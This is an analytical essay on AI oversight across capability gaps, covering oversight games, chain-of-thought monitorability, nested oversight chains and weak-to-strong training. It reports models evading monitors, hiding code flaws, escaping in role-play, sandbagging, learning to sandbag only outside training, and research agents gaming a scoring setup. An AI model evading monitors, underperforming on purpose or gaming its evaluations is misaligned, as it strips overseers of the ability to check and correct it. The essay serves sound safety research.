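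Neither design is better in both cases. On average, the design using last month's model catches more flaws unless the chance of a large gap is above about 43%. A developer that worries most about disasters might prefer the weak overseer's steadier 60% even if it thinks the chance of a large gap is lower than 43%. But the weak overseer isn't always the better choice when some failures are permanent, because the flaw it misses could be the one that causes the disaster.

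In a test Lee describes, an automated auditor working alone found one of three models that researchers had trained to sabotage, while the auditor and a human together found all three. The sample is very small, and the researchers added a person rather than a stronger AI. Still, a design that relied only on that auditor would have missed two of the three models.

The claim can also fail when a weaker overseen system, rather than a stronger overseer, narrows the gap, because some techniques need the overseen system to be capable. Garrabrant describes an AI that takes only those actions it predicts people would approve of. With perfect predictions this works as intended, but a weaker version predicts badly, and its errors can multiply until it pursues a more or less random goal. *Robustness to Scaling Down* discusses this kind of failure, whose importance its author at first underestimated.

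Finally, a stronger overseer may be less trustworthy. A technique that assumes the overseer is honest because it is too weak to scheme may stop working when the overseer is last month's model, which might make the same mistakes as the new model or cooperate with it. So the claim that large-gap techniques are at least as good at every gap is false in general. But an existing large-gap technique won't get worse if its overseer becomes more capable and stays just as honest.

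### How large a gap is large enough?

People who favour assuming small gaps also object that designing for the worst case has no natural stopping point. The reasons for making a technique handle a gap of 20 points could also justify 50, or 500. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that the less predictable sudden improvements are, the wider a developer's safety margins have to be, until adequate protection becomes economically infeasible. They accept that a company can sometimes launch a crash effort after a surprise, but consider this too expensive to be a general strategy.

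The objection is right about designs meant to survive any gap at all. Garrabrant admits that robustness to scale is very difficult, and that developers may have to rely on systems without much of it and be careful not to push them too far. However, people have several reasons for assuming the worst, and *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns against confusing them. A commenter on that post gives one reason, that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than realistic cases. A theorist may therefore study an unlimited gap without thinking any company should pay to withstand one.

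A company can instead plan for the gap between its best trusted model and the model it wants to use. If it measures that gap at 20 points and thinks the measurement could be wrong by 10, it should design for 30. This gives it a definite target, although the target will change with each new model. The margin of error is hard to choose. Large-gap designs are attractive because developers may misjudge gaps, but developers may also misjudge how wrong their measurements could be. A company with a good record of predicting its models' abilities can justify a modest margin, while one that has recently been surprised needs a wider margin or a less capable model.

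## How well weaker AI systems judge and monitor stronger ones

To decide how large a capability gap to design for, a company needs to know how much worse its overseer performs as the gap widens. Engels and colleagues tried to measure this by having language models compete in four oversight games. Each model played both roles, overseer and overseen, against every model, including itself, so 14 models gave up to 196 pairings per game.

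The win rates give each model its two game ratings, so a model might turn out to be good at catching liars and bad at lying. This table sets out the three stretches that link each game rating to the general one from Chatbot Arena:

| General rating, g | Game rating |
|---|---|
| Below g₁ | floor |
| Between g₁ and g₂ | floor + α × (g − g₁) |
| Above g₂ | ceiling |

α is how many points a model's game rating rises for each extra point of its general rating. Suppose the floor is 800, g₁ is 1,150, g₂ is 1,350 and α is 1.5. A model with a general rating of 1,250 then has a game rating of 950, and no model can have a game rating above 1,100.

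The first test was a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because 21 is within reach whatever the opponent adds. The models wrote programs that played the game against each other. The results roughly followed the expected pattern, with skill flat among the weakest models, rising with general ability, and levelling off once models had found the winning strategy. The fit was rougher among the weaker models, possibly because Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect what users like, not only what models can do.

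### Which side gains more from extra ability

The four oversight games gave quite different results.

| Game | The overseer's job | Overseen side's rating as ability rises | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one secret enemy among them | Rises | Rises faster | Overseer |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Flat | Rises | Overseer |
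| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a hidden flaw | Rises steeply | Nearly flat | Overseen system |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI escaping in a role-played story | Mostly flat | Rises | Overseer |

So the overseer gains more in three of the four games. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean a weak overseer can cope with a large capability gap in those three. In Mafia, villagers whose capability stays the same still do worse against a stronger opponent.

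In Debate and Wargames, however, the overseer's chance of winning seems to depend on its own ability and hardly at all on the gap. Suppose an overseer wins half its games, and the developer replaces the overseen system with one that is 200 points stronger. If the overseen side's slope is 1, the overseer's chance of winning falls to 24%. If the slope is 0, which is roughly what Engels and colleagues found in these two games, the overseer still wins half the time.

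Keeping the gap constant doesn't necessarily keep oversight equally effective either. Suppose the developer upgrades both models by 200 points, again starting from an even contest. If the overseer's slope is 0.6 and the overseen model's is 0, the overseer now wins 67% of the time. If the slopes are 0.1 and 0.9, a pattern more like Backdoor Code, it wins 28%. Code reviews could therefore get worse at a company that always uses its previous model as overseer, even if the gap in general ability stays the same.

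Individual lines in the table support only limited conclusions. The debaters' flat rating probably comes from the format, since a stronger model argues better for the true answer as well as the false one. Engels and colleagues expected this, and found a similar pattern on two of the three other sets of questions. On the remaining set, stronger judges did hardly any better than weaker ones. Each set had only 20 questions.

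In Wargames, a third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped. Engels and colleagues tried changing the rules so that stronger models would do better at escaping, but this had little effect. They found that all the models used similar strategies, which may be why the stronger ones didn't win more often. The outcome may also have depended more on which stories the narrator favored than on either player's skill.

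The worrying result in Backdoor Code is also partly misleading. To win, the overseen model has to produce a flaw that works and then get it past the reviewer. Stronger models were better at producing working flaws, but reviewers were no more likely to miss a working flaw when a stronger model had written it. Even the strongest models barely won more than half their games against the weakest reviewers. The steep slope therefore reflects the ability to write working code, and should level off once nearly every attempt works. These results don't show whether later models also got better at hiding flaws.

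These results come from models that are now old. Engels and colleagues ran most of the tests between February and April 2025. Their strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, and none of the 14 was trained to reason at length before answering, unlike today's leading models. The largest gap between any two models was 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so predictions for a 400-point gap go beyond the data. The researchers also told the models to deceive, because they couldn't retrain the many proprietary ones to do it. A model that had learned to deceive during training might be harder to catch. The games are also simple. People would often find the hidden flaws obvious, and playing an AI that escapes in a story is very different from escaping.

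Engels and colleagues recommend choosing oversight tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from added ability. That seems right, though a company can't always choose. If its agents write code, it needs an overseer to review that code.

### Reading the other model's reasoning

A company can at least choose what the overseer sees. In Backdoor Code, the reviewer saw only the finished program. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read that too. OpenAI built 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, to find out how much this helps (*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, 2025).

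The quantity they measure is monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict some property of another model's behaviour. In some tests, researchers slip a hint into a question and the monitor has to say whether it changed the answer. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps a model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score combines two rates, usually by multiplying them:

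score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the honest work.

OpenAI had many monitors watch the same model, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models did better when they used more computing time on each judgement. A developer can therefore make up for some of a monitor's weakness by letting it think for longer.

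Extra monitoring time helps more when the monitor can see more. In tests with o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, the same increase in monitoring time improved results more when the monitor could read the chain of thought. Even without extra time, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

These results show that a monitor's ability matters, but they don't isolate the effect of the capability gap, because every monitor in the main comparison watched the same model. A monitor that did badly might have done just as badly watching a model at its own level.

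OpenAI also varied the model being monitored. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement learning runs did not obviously reduce monitorability. OpenAI then looked at a family of models of different sizes, the largest trained with about 100 times as much computing power in initial training as the smallest. A smaller model reasoning for longer could roughly match a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a monitorability tax. However, it trained each model only once, and one didn't fit the trend.

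Monitoring also improved when researchers asked the model a follow-up question after it had finished, such as whether it had used the hint, and showed the monitor both its reply and its new reasoning. The improvement was greater when the model's original reasoning was brief. Showing the monitor only the reply helped less. Apparently the models' reasoning contained information that they withheld from the user.

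*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways that reading a chain of thought can fail. The relevant information may be missing, or it may be there in a form that the monitor can't understand. Missing information isn't always a problem. If a model doing long multiplication leaves out that 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor that knows this can fill it in.

A large capability gap could make both kinds of failure worse. A very capable model may leave out steps that are as obvious to it as 2 × 2 = 4 but that a weak monitor doesn't know. A model from last month could probably fill them in, but one from two years ago might not. The evaluations don't test this directly, but it is the most plausible way for a capability gap to make monitoring fail even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

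### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details. Sol monitored both models, so comparing its performance on an equally capable model and a more capable one is close to a test of how a one-generation capability gap affects monitoring.

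| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, but closer when the reasoning was long |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |

The score based on actions rose, but it probably would have fallen too if Sol had been too weak to follow what Astra was doing. Some of the rise means little, because in one test Astra was just worse than Sol at hiding a violation, and in others the monitor had misjudged Sol's transcripts. But in two tests Astra disclosed more in its final answers about what had influenced them, which OpenAI counts as a real improvement.

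Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often omitted or downplayed the evidence the monitor needed. At longer, matched lengths of reasoning, the difference between the two models largely disappeared in three environments but remained in two others. In one of those two, which involved health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Even a much more capable monitor would struggle to detect the opinion's influence from the reasoning alone.

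The capability gap may still contribute to the difficulty of monitoring. OpenAI suggests that Astra has less need to put its reasoning into words, and a more capable model can presumably solve more problems without writing anything down. If so, models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable because they leave less written reasoning to check, and using a stronger overseer would only partly solve the problem.

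A reported fall in monitorability can be a statistical artefact, as Guan and colleagues found with one in their own earlier work. It came from a sandbagging test that compared a model's answers with and without a prompt to underperform, using 30 attempts each way. Late in training the prompt had almost no effect, but on some problems the model still did slightly worse with it by chance. The monitor then lost marks for failing to notice sandbagging that hadn't happened. To correct this, they use some of the attempts to decide which problems show a real effect, and the rest to score the monitor. OpenAI used the corrected method for Astra, so the same mistake is unlikely to explain its results.

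OpenAI's concern about Astra rests largely on tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring and it sometimes succeeded. In OpenAI's alignment tests as a whole, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The company says it won't accept a decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It also wants auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

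Two further reports suggest that how developers build a model affects its monitorability, regardless of its capability. Fortune (2026) covered Astra's reported use of looped transformers, a design that can do more of its computation internally. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might take the idea further until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor. The method doesn't use feedback from any particular monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade one.

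### Telling the monitor what to look for

Monitors can also fail when they have all the evidence. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine models on a privacy problem involving an assistant that serves many customers. When one customer asks for a piece of their own data, the monitor has to decide whether the assistant's reply contains someone else's data.

Some leaks are impossible to spot. If a customer asks for their delivery address and gets another customer's, the reply looks perfectly normal. Other leaks are obvious, such as a reply that gives a blood type as the delivery address. By changing the mix, Xu could calculate exactly how well an ideal monitor would do:

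best possible accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × TV

Accuracy here is the average of the share of leaks the monitor blocks and the share of clean replies it approves. Total variation distance (TV) ranges from 0, when leaks and clean replies look the same, to 1, when they never do. In Xu's test, TV equals the share of leaks that are obvious. If half the leaks are obvious, an ideal monitor blocks that half and approves every clean reply, for an accuracy of 75%.

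When every leak was obvious, a 20-line program scored 100%, while the nine models averaged 60.9% and the best of them reached 70%. Guessing would have scored 50%.

More capable models did not clearly do better. The rank correlation between capability and the size of the shortfall was 0.15 (p = 0.71). But with only nine models, a correlation has to be around 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so this result doesn't rule out a moderate link.

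Xu then added one instruction telling the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested both with and without this instruction, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The instruction made no real difference when the leaks were impossible to spot.

To catch those leaks, a monitor needs more evidence. One way to get it is to run the same request again with a different customer's data elsewhere in the system. If the reply changes, it must have depended on that data. Xu tested this with and without an explicit rule for comparing the replies:

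| What the monitor had | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 50.5% | 50.4% (it had to imagine the second) |
| Replies from two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true data | 68.2% | 100% |

The bottom row shows results from six models. Even when given the correct answer, they got nearly a third of cases wrong without the rule. No amount of reasoning about a hypothetical second run could replace actually doing one.

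The subtitle of Xu's paper, that what monitors miss "is not capability", goes further than the evidence. Xu acknowledges that the effect of the added instruction overturned his earlier claim that the shortfall was independent of capability. He also acknowledges that capability might explain some of the remaining 16.2 points. The monitors were fairly old, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 among the strongest. Most importantly, they weren't watching a more capable model that might be trying to fool them, so the experiment is evidence about the overseer's ability and instructions but not direct evidence about the capability gap.

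Instructions that work well for one task don't always work for another. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, where a model's verdict depends on what the user believes. With two runs and a comparison rule, accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the monitor. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% without the rule to 89% with it.

A precise instruction can also cause a monitor to miss problems the instruction doesn't cover. In Xu's experiment, monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks through a detail mentioned in passing. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks through the passing detail, but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies. A capable model evading its overseer would naturally choose a place the instructions didn't mention. I would expect a more capable overseer to help most in these cases, since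 it might detect a problem that nobody had thought to describe.

More capable judges can also miss simple things. Two leading models checked an early version of Xu's test and approved all 40 of its categories. A basic statistical check then showed that in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the other customer's value was larger or later, so a monitor could score well just by distrusting larger or later values. Fixing this flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

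### What matters most

On this evidence, task design matters most, particularly what the overseer can see. Task design determined which side gained from extra ability in the four games, and whether success was possible in Xu's privacy test. Reading the chain of thought helped in almost every setting OpenAI tried. Instructions probably matter second most, at least for problems that somebody has foreseen, and they are very easy to improve. The size of the capability gap seems to matter a lot for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

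That last judgement is the least well supported, because none of these studies tested a wide gap between current models. Engels and colleagues varied both the overseeing model and the model being overseen, but used models from early 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's main comparison of monitors tested them all on one model, and its Astra results cover a gap of one generation. Xu varied only the monitor.

A better experiment would vary the judge, the model being judged, what the judge sees and the judge's instructions together. Researchers could take five models, from a two-year-old one to the latest, and have each do 200 tasks, producing 1,000 transcripts for which the right verdict is known. Each model would then judge every transcript six times, seeing only the actions, only the reasoning, or both, with either general or specific instructions. That comes to 30,000 judgements. Xu made about 27,000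 calls to models for roughly $6, and although long transcripts and the latest models would cost far more, the judging should be affordable. Producing transcripts with known verdicts would be harder. Some should come from models that researchers have trained to misbehave, because a model instructed to misbehave may do it differently. Some should also contain failures that the specific instructions don't cover, or the experiment would overstate how much those instructions help.

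If oversight depends on the capability gap, making the overseer ten points more capable should help about as much as making the overseen system ten points more capable hurts. If only the overseer's capability matters, as in Debate, making the overseen system more capable should have no effect. The researchers should also compare chains of thought of similar length, so that they don't mistake a model that writes less for one that is too clever to follow.

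The results would help a developer choose between last month's model and the two-year-old one as a reviewer. If the old model does nearly as well when it can read the reasoning and has a good checklist, the developer can keep the reviewer it trusts. But if the old model's score drops with each new model it reviews, regardless of what it can see or what the checklist says, the developer has to replace it or give the new model work that the old one can still check.

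## Whether a chain of small gaps can span a large one

If the two-year-old model can't follow the newest model's work, it may still be useful as the first overseer in a chain of nested oversight. Each model in the chain, once checked, would oversee a slightly more capable one.

Engels and colleagues calculated how likely such a chain is to work. Suppose a developer trusts a model with a general rating of 1,000 and wants to use it to oversee one rated 1,500. In a single step, the trusted model oversees the 1,500 model directly. In two steps, it first oversees a model rated 1,250, and if that goes well, the 1,250 model becomes the trusted overseer of the 1,500 model. With five steps, each step covers a gap of 100 points.

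Every step has to succeed, because a model that got past its overseer can't be relied on to oversee anything else. The chances therefore multiply, so if each of ten steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works about 35% of the time. For the chain to reach 90%, each step has to work about 99% of the time. Adding steps makes each one easier but gives the chain more places to fail.

The calculation uses two gaps between the first overseer and the final target. The general gap is the difference in their general ability, which is 500 points in this example. The domain gap is specific to the oversight game and equals the target's rating at evading oversight minus the first overseer's rating at overseeing. The two gaps can differ a lot because some games favour one side.

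If each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role (both slopes equal 1), then

chance that all n steps succeed = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n) / 400))]^n

Here G is the general gap, D is the domain gap and G/n is the size of each step. G − D is the advantage the overseer would have in the game if both models had the same general rating. So in each step the overseen model leads by the step size minus this advantage.

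### When extra steps help

If the general gap is 500 points and the domain gap is 300, the overseer would have a 200-point advantage at equal ability. In a single step, the target leads by 300 points and the overseer wins 15% of the time. With two steps of 250, the overseen model leads by only 50 points in each, so the overseer wins each step 43% of the time and both steps 18% of the time. With three steps, the overseer is slightly ahead in each, but its chance of winning all three falls to 16%.

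Changing the domain gap changes the answer:

| Domain gap | Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 50% | 65% | 66% |
| 300 | 200 | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| 600 | −100 | 3% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

A chain helps only where the overseer has the advantage at equal ability. As the steps get smaller, each contest becomes more like one between equals. If the overseer usually loses to an equal, more steps give it more chances to lose. Even odds aren't good enough either, since an overseer that wins half its contests wins two in a row only a quarter of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when the two gaps are the same size.

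A slight advantage may not be enough either. With a domain gap of 400, an overseer of equal ability is 100 points ahead, but oversight succeeds 9.1% of the time with one step and 8.8% with two.

The formula also implies that steps can be too small. With a domain gap of 300, twenty steps of 25 points would work about 0.2% of the time, far less often than a single leap. When the game overwhelmingly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10) / 400, or one step for every 174 points. Under this model, even a developer with an excellent oversight method should take fairly large steps.

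### What the games predict

Engels and colleagues then applied the calculation to their four games, using the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each game. For a general gap of 400, they estimate that oversight would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other games' results but barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Random players almost never win the other games. The estimates fall as the gap grows, and Engels and colleagues describe success as close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, although in Debate it levels off at around 50%.

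In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where overseers gain more from extra ability than the models they oversee, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and a single step is best for larger ones. This is probably because the reviewers start ahead but gain less from extra ability, so a long chain eventually reaches models that are better at writing flaws than equally capable reviewers are at finding them.

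These percentages are rough because they are extrapolated beyond the gaps that Engels and colleagues tested, by assuming that skill keeps rising in a straight line. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for Backdoor Code, where the overseen side's skill rises steeply but should level off.

Another problem is that the games measure only how often an overseer catches bad behaviour. A chain also requires the developer to turn each model it checks into one it can trust, so the real chance of success could be lower. In Backdoor Code, for example, the overseer wins by catching a flaw that the other model wrote. A developer wouldn't normally promote that other model to overseer. It would have to fix the model first or find another.

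Even a fairly reliable chain may not be reliable enough if a developer has to repeat the process. Suppose each attempt works 90% of the time, a failure means losing control permanently, and the developer makes one attempt a year. The chance of still being in control drops below half after about 6.6 years. At 99.9% per attempt, it takes about 693 years. Engels and colleagues compare the problem with nuclear power, where US policy aims to keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. The failure rates in their four games are all far higher than that.

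### When one step affects the next

Multiplying the chances this way is right only if the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the steps may not be, and that dependence between them could make errors grow or shrink.

The formula could greatly underestimate how often a chain of small steps succeeds, because it treats the steps as independent. In the chain of twenty steps, it gives the overseer a 27% chance of losing each one, regardless of how the earlier steps went. But a model 25 points ahead of its predecessor may be very similar to it, so if the predecessor is trustworthy, the new model probably is too. The chain would succeed 0.2% of the time if the steps were independent, but 73% of the time, as often as any single step, if they all succeeded or failed together. The games don't measure how much the outcome of one step depends on the others.

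The formula also leaves out failures that a developer finds and repairs between steps. Suppose each of three steps works 80% of the time, so the whole chain works 51% of the time. If the developer finds and repairs half of the failures before the faulty model starts overseeing another, each step effectively works 90% of the time and the chain works 73% of the time.

On the other hand, a step can appear to succeed and still pass a fault on to the next. A new model may be safe enough to pass every check but slightly worse than its predecessor at noticing a certain kind of deception. Suppose three steps would each work 90% of the time on their own, but small inherited faults make each step 10 percentage points less likely to work than the one before. The chances become 90%, 80% and 70%, and the chance that all three work falls from 73% to 50%, even though nobody missed an obviously dangerous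 model.

There is some evidence that faults can build up like this. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studied models in which each version taught the next. The models gave safe answers at first but became increasingly willing to help with harmful requests over successive rounds, although the material they learned from looked harmless. Their performance on mathematics and following instructions held up, so a developer that tested only those abilities wouldn't have noticed anything wrong.

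This experiment didn't test nested oversight, however, because the models stayed the same size throughout and no separate overseer decided whether each version was fit to teach the next. An ordinary safety test would have caught the change, since that is how Abdel Sadek and colleagues found it. Their experiment is a good reason to repeat the full set of safety tests at every step rather than assume that a safe teacher produces a safe student.

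Repeating the tests helps less if the tests get worse. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that developers who revise an evaluator using outputs it previously approved may reinforce its blind spots in each round. For example, an overseer that tends to miss flaws in long programs will approve some flawed ones. If the developer then uses those programs as examples of good code to train the next overseer, that overseer may be even more likely to miss such flaws. A fixed set of test cases with answers that people have checked would provide some protection.

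Dependence also makes it harder to combine the evidence at any one step. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer who misjudges how the uncertainties in individual results are related can reach the wrong overall safety assessment even if every result is right. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a scheming model. All three would miss it 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but could miss it 10% of the time if they shared a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that methods such as debate can handle this problem well.

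Whether a real chain does better or worse than the formula predicts probably depends on which kind of dependence is stronger. Similarity between successive models helps if the first one is trustworthy, but if it has a hidden fault, similarity makes the fault more likely to persist in later models.

### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's labels

In training, a step can partly succeed. A student might learn most of what its weak supervisor was trying to teach and also pick up a few of the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers measure the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

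PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the score the same strong model reaches when researchers train it on correct answers. With a supervisor score of 60%, a student score of 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

OpenAI researchers introduced this measure in 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the effect of the gap depended on the task. The researchers also tried a chain, with two intermediate models between the weakest supervisor and the strongest student.

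| Task | How PGR changed with the gap | Did intermediate models help? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Rose as the student got larger, often to more than 0.5 | Slightly |
| Chess puzzles | Above 0.4 for some small gaps, near 0 with the weakest supervisors | Yes, especially for the largest students |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 0.1, and rarely above 0.2 even for small gaps | No |

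Intermediate models helped on the task where small steps worked well and large ones didn't. In the language tests, a larger student already recovered more of the gap, so there was less reason to break up the step. When predicting preferences, students learned little even from supervisors close to their own level. As in the oversight games, a chain is only useful if its individual steps work.

Another method in the study gave the student some credit for being confident in its own answer, even when its supervisor disagreed. On the language tests, this raised the typical PGR across the largest gap from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but across small gaps it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

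Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, but larger students copied fewer, so small steps could also be more likely to pass the same mistakes along a chain. But when the gap was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to PGR on the language tests, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

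The study may overstate how well weak supervision would work on systems more capable than people. Its models were first trained on a huge amount of human writing, so the weak labels may only have had to bring out abilities the models had learned from human examples. A system with abilities that no human example shows might be harder to train this way.

Two papers also found that intermediate models are a partial remedy. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examined strong models that misbehave only where their weak supervisor can't detect it. Adding an intermediate model consistently reduced this deception, probably because its knowledge covered some cases the weak model's didn't, but didn't eliminate it. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a step between a weak teacher and GPT-4o mini. This partly protected the final model's accuracy,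 but the weak teacher still did too much damage.

### Choosing which labels to pass on

A developer can also try to remove a supervisor's mistakes before the student sees them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activity whether each of the supervisor's answers was correct. They then trained the student only on the answers the network rated most reliable.

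They tested this with chess puzzles and the Qwen3 family of models, starting from a supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. The table shows the percentage of puzzles the students solved.

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the weakest model, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
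| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Directly from the weakest model, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct answers | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

For the largest student, the chain alone added 1 point and filtering alone added 6. Together they added about 10. Most of the benefit therefore came from filtering, but the chain helped more once the unreliable labels were gone. This may be because unfiltered mistakes pass from one student to the next and cancel out much of what the chain gains.

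Filtered labels from weak models beat correct answers, but this doesn't mean that mistakes are good for students. The correct answers were the official solutions to an equal number of ordinary puzzles, whereas the filter favoured easier puzzles, which may have been better training material for some students. About 95% of the labels that passed the weakest model's filter were correct, and sometimes the supervisor's move was stronger than the official solution.

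The filter needs correct answers to learn from, which in the chess test came from other puzzles in the same collection. In further tests on general knowledge and mathematics, a filter trained on one set of questions worked on a different set in the same format, but it did worse when the format changed. Developers might have nothing suitable to train a filter on if nobody can check the system's work. The results also don't show how well filtering would work with a supervisor that deliberately misled its student, because the chess models were trying to solve the puzzles.

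### Using AI to find better methods

AI systems may be able to find better ways for a weaker model to train a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt from April, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI's student models had done worst in 2023.

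Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached 0.97, almost matching the result of training on correct answers, and their work cost about $18,000.

This isn't an entirely fair measure of how well the methods work, because the Claude agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see a score each time, which let them adapt their methods to that particular test. They also looked for ways around the problem. When the task was to predict whether a program was right, one agent ran the program against some tests instead. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified such entries, but Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

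Trying the methods on new tasks was a better test. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the scores of the human-tuned methods. The next best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's own initial judgements, which were much weaker on code.

Anthropic then tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training systems. The idea had reached 0.78 with the small models. On Sonnet 4 it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the margin of error. Wen and colleagues tried only a simple way of drawing out the model's own preferences, and they suspect it didn't work well enough. Anthropic also says that its agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they work with.

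The 0.97 result is impressive as automated research, but it is weak evidence that developers can now train across large gaps. The agents could improve their methods because someone had the correct answers and could score every attempt. Developers have no such score when the student is better than anyone who could mark its work.

The method Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4 estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong, and in those cases relies more on the student's own view. That is sensible if the student is honest and just needs help showing what it knows. Another drawback, however, is that if the developer suspects the student of scheming, the method would let that student correct its supervisor.

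### Training a model that holds back

The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally...* describes how Ryd and colleagues tested weak supervision on models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. One team prepared a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that gave plausible but wrong answers, and the other tried to train it to use its full ability.

For supervision, the second team had only weaker models, GPT-4o mini ("weak") and Llama 3.1 8B ("very weak"), and ten examples with verified answers. The tasks covered mathematics, science and programming. The opposing team knew how the training would work and could prepare for it, which should make the results conservative.

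The training methods were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the supervisor decides which answers to reward. The table shows how much of the model's full performance each method recovered.

| Training method | Weak supervisor | Very weak supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the supervisor's answers | 85% to 94% | Only 40% on mathematics |
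| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost always failed | Almost always failed |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88% to 99% | 88% to 99% |

Reinforcement learning failed because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced its supervisor, so the reward went up without any gain in accuracy. Imitating even a poor supervisor seems to have broken the model's habit of answering wrongly, so it sometimes tried correct answers, which the supervisor could then reward. With the combined method, the gap between supervisor and model mattered much less than with imitation alone.

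Imitating only the ten verified examples recovered 83% to 99% of performance, about as much as imitating the weak supervisor. Reinforcement learning on the same examples failed because the model never tried the correct answers that would have earned a reward. If the result holds for more realistic models, a developer with a few answers it is sure of might not need an AI supervisor for this job. That could help with difficult work, where a developer may be able to check ten answers very carefully but not thousands.

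Sandbagging that researchers train into a model may be easier to remove than sandbagging a model develops by itself. The tasks were also short, and The Decoder notes that a model doing a long research project could cause trouble in much subtler ways, such as reading the wrong data file.

The method also depends on the model being unable to tell training from ordinary use. When the researchers gave it clues about which was which, the share of performance recovered with the very weak supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly during training while keeping its ability to sandbag afterwards.

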